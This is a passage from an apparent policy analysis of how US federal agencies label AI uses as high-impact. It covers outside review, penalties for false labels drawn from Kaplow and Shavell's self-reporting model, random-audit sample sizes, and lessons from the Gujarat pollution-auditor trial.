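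Entries rarely contain this much detail. In 2024, Veterans Affairs compared its radiology tool Nediser to a resident who drafts reports for a senior doctor to review. In 2025, it wrote that the system "always requires human in the loop". Neither description includes how often doctors change the drafts. That figure would be better evidence of the tool's influence, although doctors might also leave drafts unchanged because the drafts are good.

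### A presumption that only an outside body can lift

OMB could copy the EU's rule for the largest general-purpose models, under which a developer's challenge to its model's classification has no effect until the regulator accepts it. Every use on OMB's list of risky purposes would then stay in the high-impact category until an outside body agreed to remove it.

The existing caseload would be manageable. One reviewer spending three days on each of the 110 rebuttals from 2025 could finish them in about a year and a half. But the presumption would have to depend on the tool's purpose alone, or agencies could avoid the review by choosing "not high-impact". That requirement would increase the caseload by an unknown amount.

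Delay is the main drawback. Agencies already need OMB's approval for some surveys of the public, and Brookings reports that approval can take six to nine months. A deadline would not entirely solve the problem, because if silence counted as approval, an overloaded reviewer would end up approving requests it had not reviewed, and if silence counted as refusal, agencies would still wait. A reasonable alternative would be to let the agency run a small pilot with a fixed end date while it waits.

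It is also hard to decide who should review the requests. OMB has the authority, but it is pressing agencies to adopt AI quickly. GAO is more independent, but it belongs to Congress, and the separation of powers would probably prevent it from making binding decisions for executive agencies. A panel of officials from other agencies might work. The IRS's internal board is quicker but less independent, and it is too early to know whether it will overrule many managers.

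### Penalties for false labels

People and companies also report on themselves in other areas of law, for example when a driver reports an accident or a company discloses a chemical spill. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when self-reporting helps the authorities.

In their basic model, people choose whether to commit a harmful act. Without self-reporting, the authority examines everyone with probability p and imposes a fine s on those it catches. A violator therefore expects to lose p × s on average. Now suppose the authority lets violators confess and pay a fixed charge of

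r = p × s

If the fine for a violation is $1 million and the chance of an examination is 10%, a company that confesses is charged $100,000. This is no more than it would pay on average by staying silent, so violators confess. A violation costs the same on average as before, so the same companies commit one, but the authority no longer has to examine those that confess. If 200 of 1,000 companies are violators, it would examine 80 companies instead of 100, saving $1 million at $50,000 per examination.

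Kaplow and Shavell also find that when acts cause different amounts of harm, the best scheme imposes the maximum penalty for lying and most often examines people who report no harm. The federal inventory works in nearly the opposite way, since agencies must answer the most questions about uses they have labeled high-impact.

The result assumes that people compare costs rationally and know their chance of being caught, that examinations are accurate, and that reports cost nothing to process. The paper relaxes some of these assumptions. Self-reporting becomes more attractive if people dislike risk, and its advantage grows if examinations sometimes fail, but it can stop being worthwhile if each report is expensive to process. According to the paper, people may stay silent in practice because the reward for confessing is too small or because they think they are unlikely to be caught. A company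 may also not know that a chemical it uses is regulated.

In the model, the authority chooses the charge for confessing, but in self-classification the cost of a high-impact label is the cost of the safeguards it requires. If the safeguards cost $400,000 and the chance of an audit is 10%, the penalty for a false label would have to be at least $4 million for the expected penalty to match that cost. Regulators must also still examine systems labeled high-impact to check that the safeguards exist.

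If auditors miss a fifth of false labels, the penalty in this example has to rise to $5 million to remain a deterrent. If they also reject a fifth of correct low-risk labels, an honest agency expects to lose 0.1 × 0.2 × $5 million = $100,000 on each low-risk system. It would save money by labeling a harmless tool high-impact whenever the safeguards cost less than $100,000. Large penalties will therefore encourage over-labeling unless the test for high-impact is clear.

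Making safeguards cheaper would help without this side effect. If shared testing tools halved the cost of safeguards, the necessary penalty would halve too. Brookings recommends shared AI toolkits and technical help across agencies, mainly to speed up adoption, but these could also reduce what agencies spend when they choose the correct label.

Fines make little sense for federal agencies, because the money would only move from one part of the government to another. Suspending an agency's use of a falsely labeled tool would be more effective. The suspension could, for example, last six months even if the agency added the safeguards sooner. By the logic of Kaplow and Shavell's model, an agency that corrected its own label before an audit would avoid the suspension.

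### Random audits of low-risk labels

Penalties deter mislabeling only if someone checks the labels. For the 2025 inventory, a reviewer would sample from the roughly 3,050 entries that agencies labeled "not high-impact" or left unlabeled.

Suppose 5% of those labels are wrong. The chance that a random sample of n labels contains no errors is then 0.95^n. For n = 59 this is just under 0.05, so a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong label. The sample needed for the same chance grows quickly as errors become rarer.

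| Share of labels that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that auditors recognize every wrong label they see. If they miss a third of the wrong labels, they need to check 89 cases rather than 59 when the error rate is 5%.

One clear case proves that some labels are wrong, but estimating how many are wrong requires a sample large enough to distinguish a high error rate from chance. If auditors found three wrong labels in a sample of 59, their best estimate would be about 5%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 1% to 14%, or about 30 to 430 wrong labels in the inventory. They would need a sample of about 400 to estimate a 5% rate to within two percentage points.

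Even if a sample of 59 systems contained no errors, the error rate across the inventory could still be almost 5%, or about 150 systems.

Auditors should also review every downgrade. A random sample of 59 has a 58% chance of including none of the 28 uses that agencies moved directly to "not high-impact". Those 28 are some of the most informative cases, because an agency once thought each of them risky. Adding all 44 known downgrades would bring the audit to about 100 cases. Auditors would have to report the added cases separately from the random sample, because combining them would distort the estimated error rate.

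If one person spent a week on each case, including interviews with the staff who use the tool, those 100 cases would take them a little over two years. A sample of 400 would take almost nine years.

Auditors will sometimes be wrong too, and when most labels are right, a large share of their rejections can be mistakes. Suppose 1,000 low-risk labels include 50 wrong ones, and an auditor judges 90% of cases correctly. The auditor catches 45 of the wrong labels but also rejects 95 of the 950 correct ones, so about two thirds of the rejections are mistakes. If a second auditor with the same accuracy had to agree before a label changed, mistaken rejections would fall to about 10, while correct rejections would fall only to about 40. The second auditor adds little, however, if both make the same mistakes, such as misreading "principal basis" in the same way.

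### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

An audit is of little use if the auditor has a reason to report good news. There is unusually strong evidence on this from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year trial with 473 plants. Working with the state regulator, they randomly placed about half of the plants under a new system with four changes:

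1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per plant (about $900). Plants under the old system reported paying an average of 24,000, which was often too little to cover the measurements.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the re-measurements earned more.

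Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% were over when re-measured. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using better auditors.

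The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their water pollution. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research center J-PAL, reports a 28% reduction for air and water together, but the trial found no statistically significant effect on air pollution alone. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

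Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. When a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, the regulator usually threatened to close it or cut off its power, but it rarely did so for small violations. Honest audits therefore changed behavior mainly where bad results had serious consequences. More accurate audits of AI labels may achieve little if agencies can ignore the findings.

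The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They could not test the four changes separately, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, Gujarat cited the findings in its revised audit rules of January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, according to J-PAL.

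The old system limited an audit firm to three consecutive years with the same plant and let the regulator withdraw a dishonest auditor's license, but these rules did not overcome the incentive to please the client. AI companies have the same conflict of interest when they hire their own auditors, as they will under the White House Accord. They could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors.

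Re-checking is less well suited to AI classification. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same technology, usually within a couple of weeks. But two honest reviewers of an AI tool can disagree about whether its score is a principal basis for a decision, and paying them a bonus for agreeing might only teach them to guess each other's answers. Re-checking would work better for things that both reviewers can measure, such as the computation used to train a model or how often employees reject a tool's advice.

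There may also be too few auditors for random assignment to make much difference. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but few organizations can evaluate the most capable AI models, and they need weeks to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they have a lot to learn about each client.

OMB could run a cheaper version for federal agencies by randomly assigning the independent review of each impact assessment to qualified staff from other agencies, though this would take them away from their own work.

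### Delay, scarce expertise and secrecy

Stricter classification can keep useful tools from people who need them. Brookings interviewed current and former government technologists and found that even talented ones may choose safer, conventional approaches when they are not confident that their leaders will support experiments. If an agency abandons a good tool to avoid a dispute over its risk classification, someone waiting for a diagnosis or a benefit can be worse off.

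The six changes differ a lot in how much delay they cause. Written reasons, identifiers and audits of existing labels cause almost none, because the agency can keep using the system in the meantime. A broader test and outside approval cause more, so they need stronger evidence that they would catch serious errors. Too little caution also does harm. Brookings points to failures in the Netherlands and Australia that caused financial and psychological hardship, and the Dutch failure contributed to the collapse of the government.

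The government also has few AI specialists to do reviews. Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal technical job listings since 2016, and only a little over 1,600 of them mentioned AI. Since the start of 2025, agencies have posted just 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise. But auditing an agency's risk label mostly means learning how employees use a tool's output, and ordinary auditors can do much of that. The shortage is more serious for frontier models, because reviewers have to understand the technology itself and AI companies compete to hire the same people.

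Secrecy is a good reason to limit what auditors publish, but a weaker reason to prevent audits. An auditor with the right clearance could draw the sample from OMB's full list, which includes entries withheld from the public, and publish the number of wrong labels at each agency without describing the systems. Defense and intelligence systems that are exempt would need a separate review.

When an AI company redacts an auditor's evidence, a second auditor with the same access could publish an independent conclusion. Adding a second auditor would roughly double the cost and expose more of the company's secrets, so it makes the most sense for decisions with the largest consequences, such as whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.
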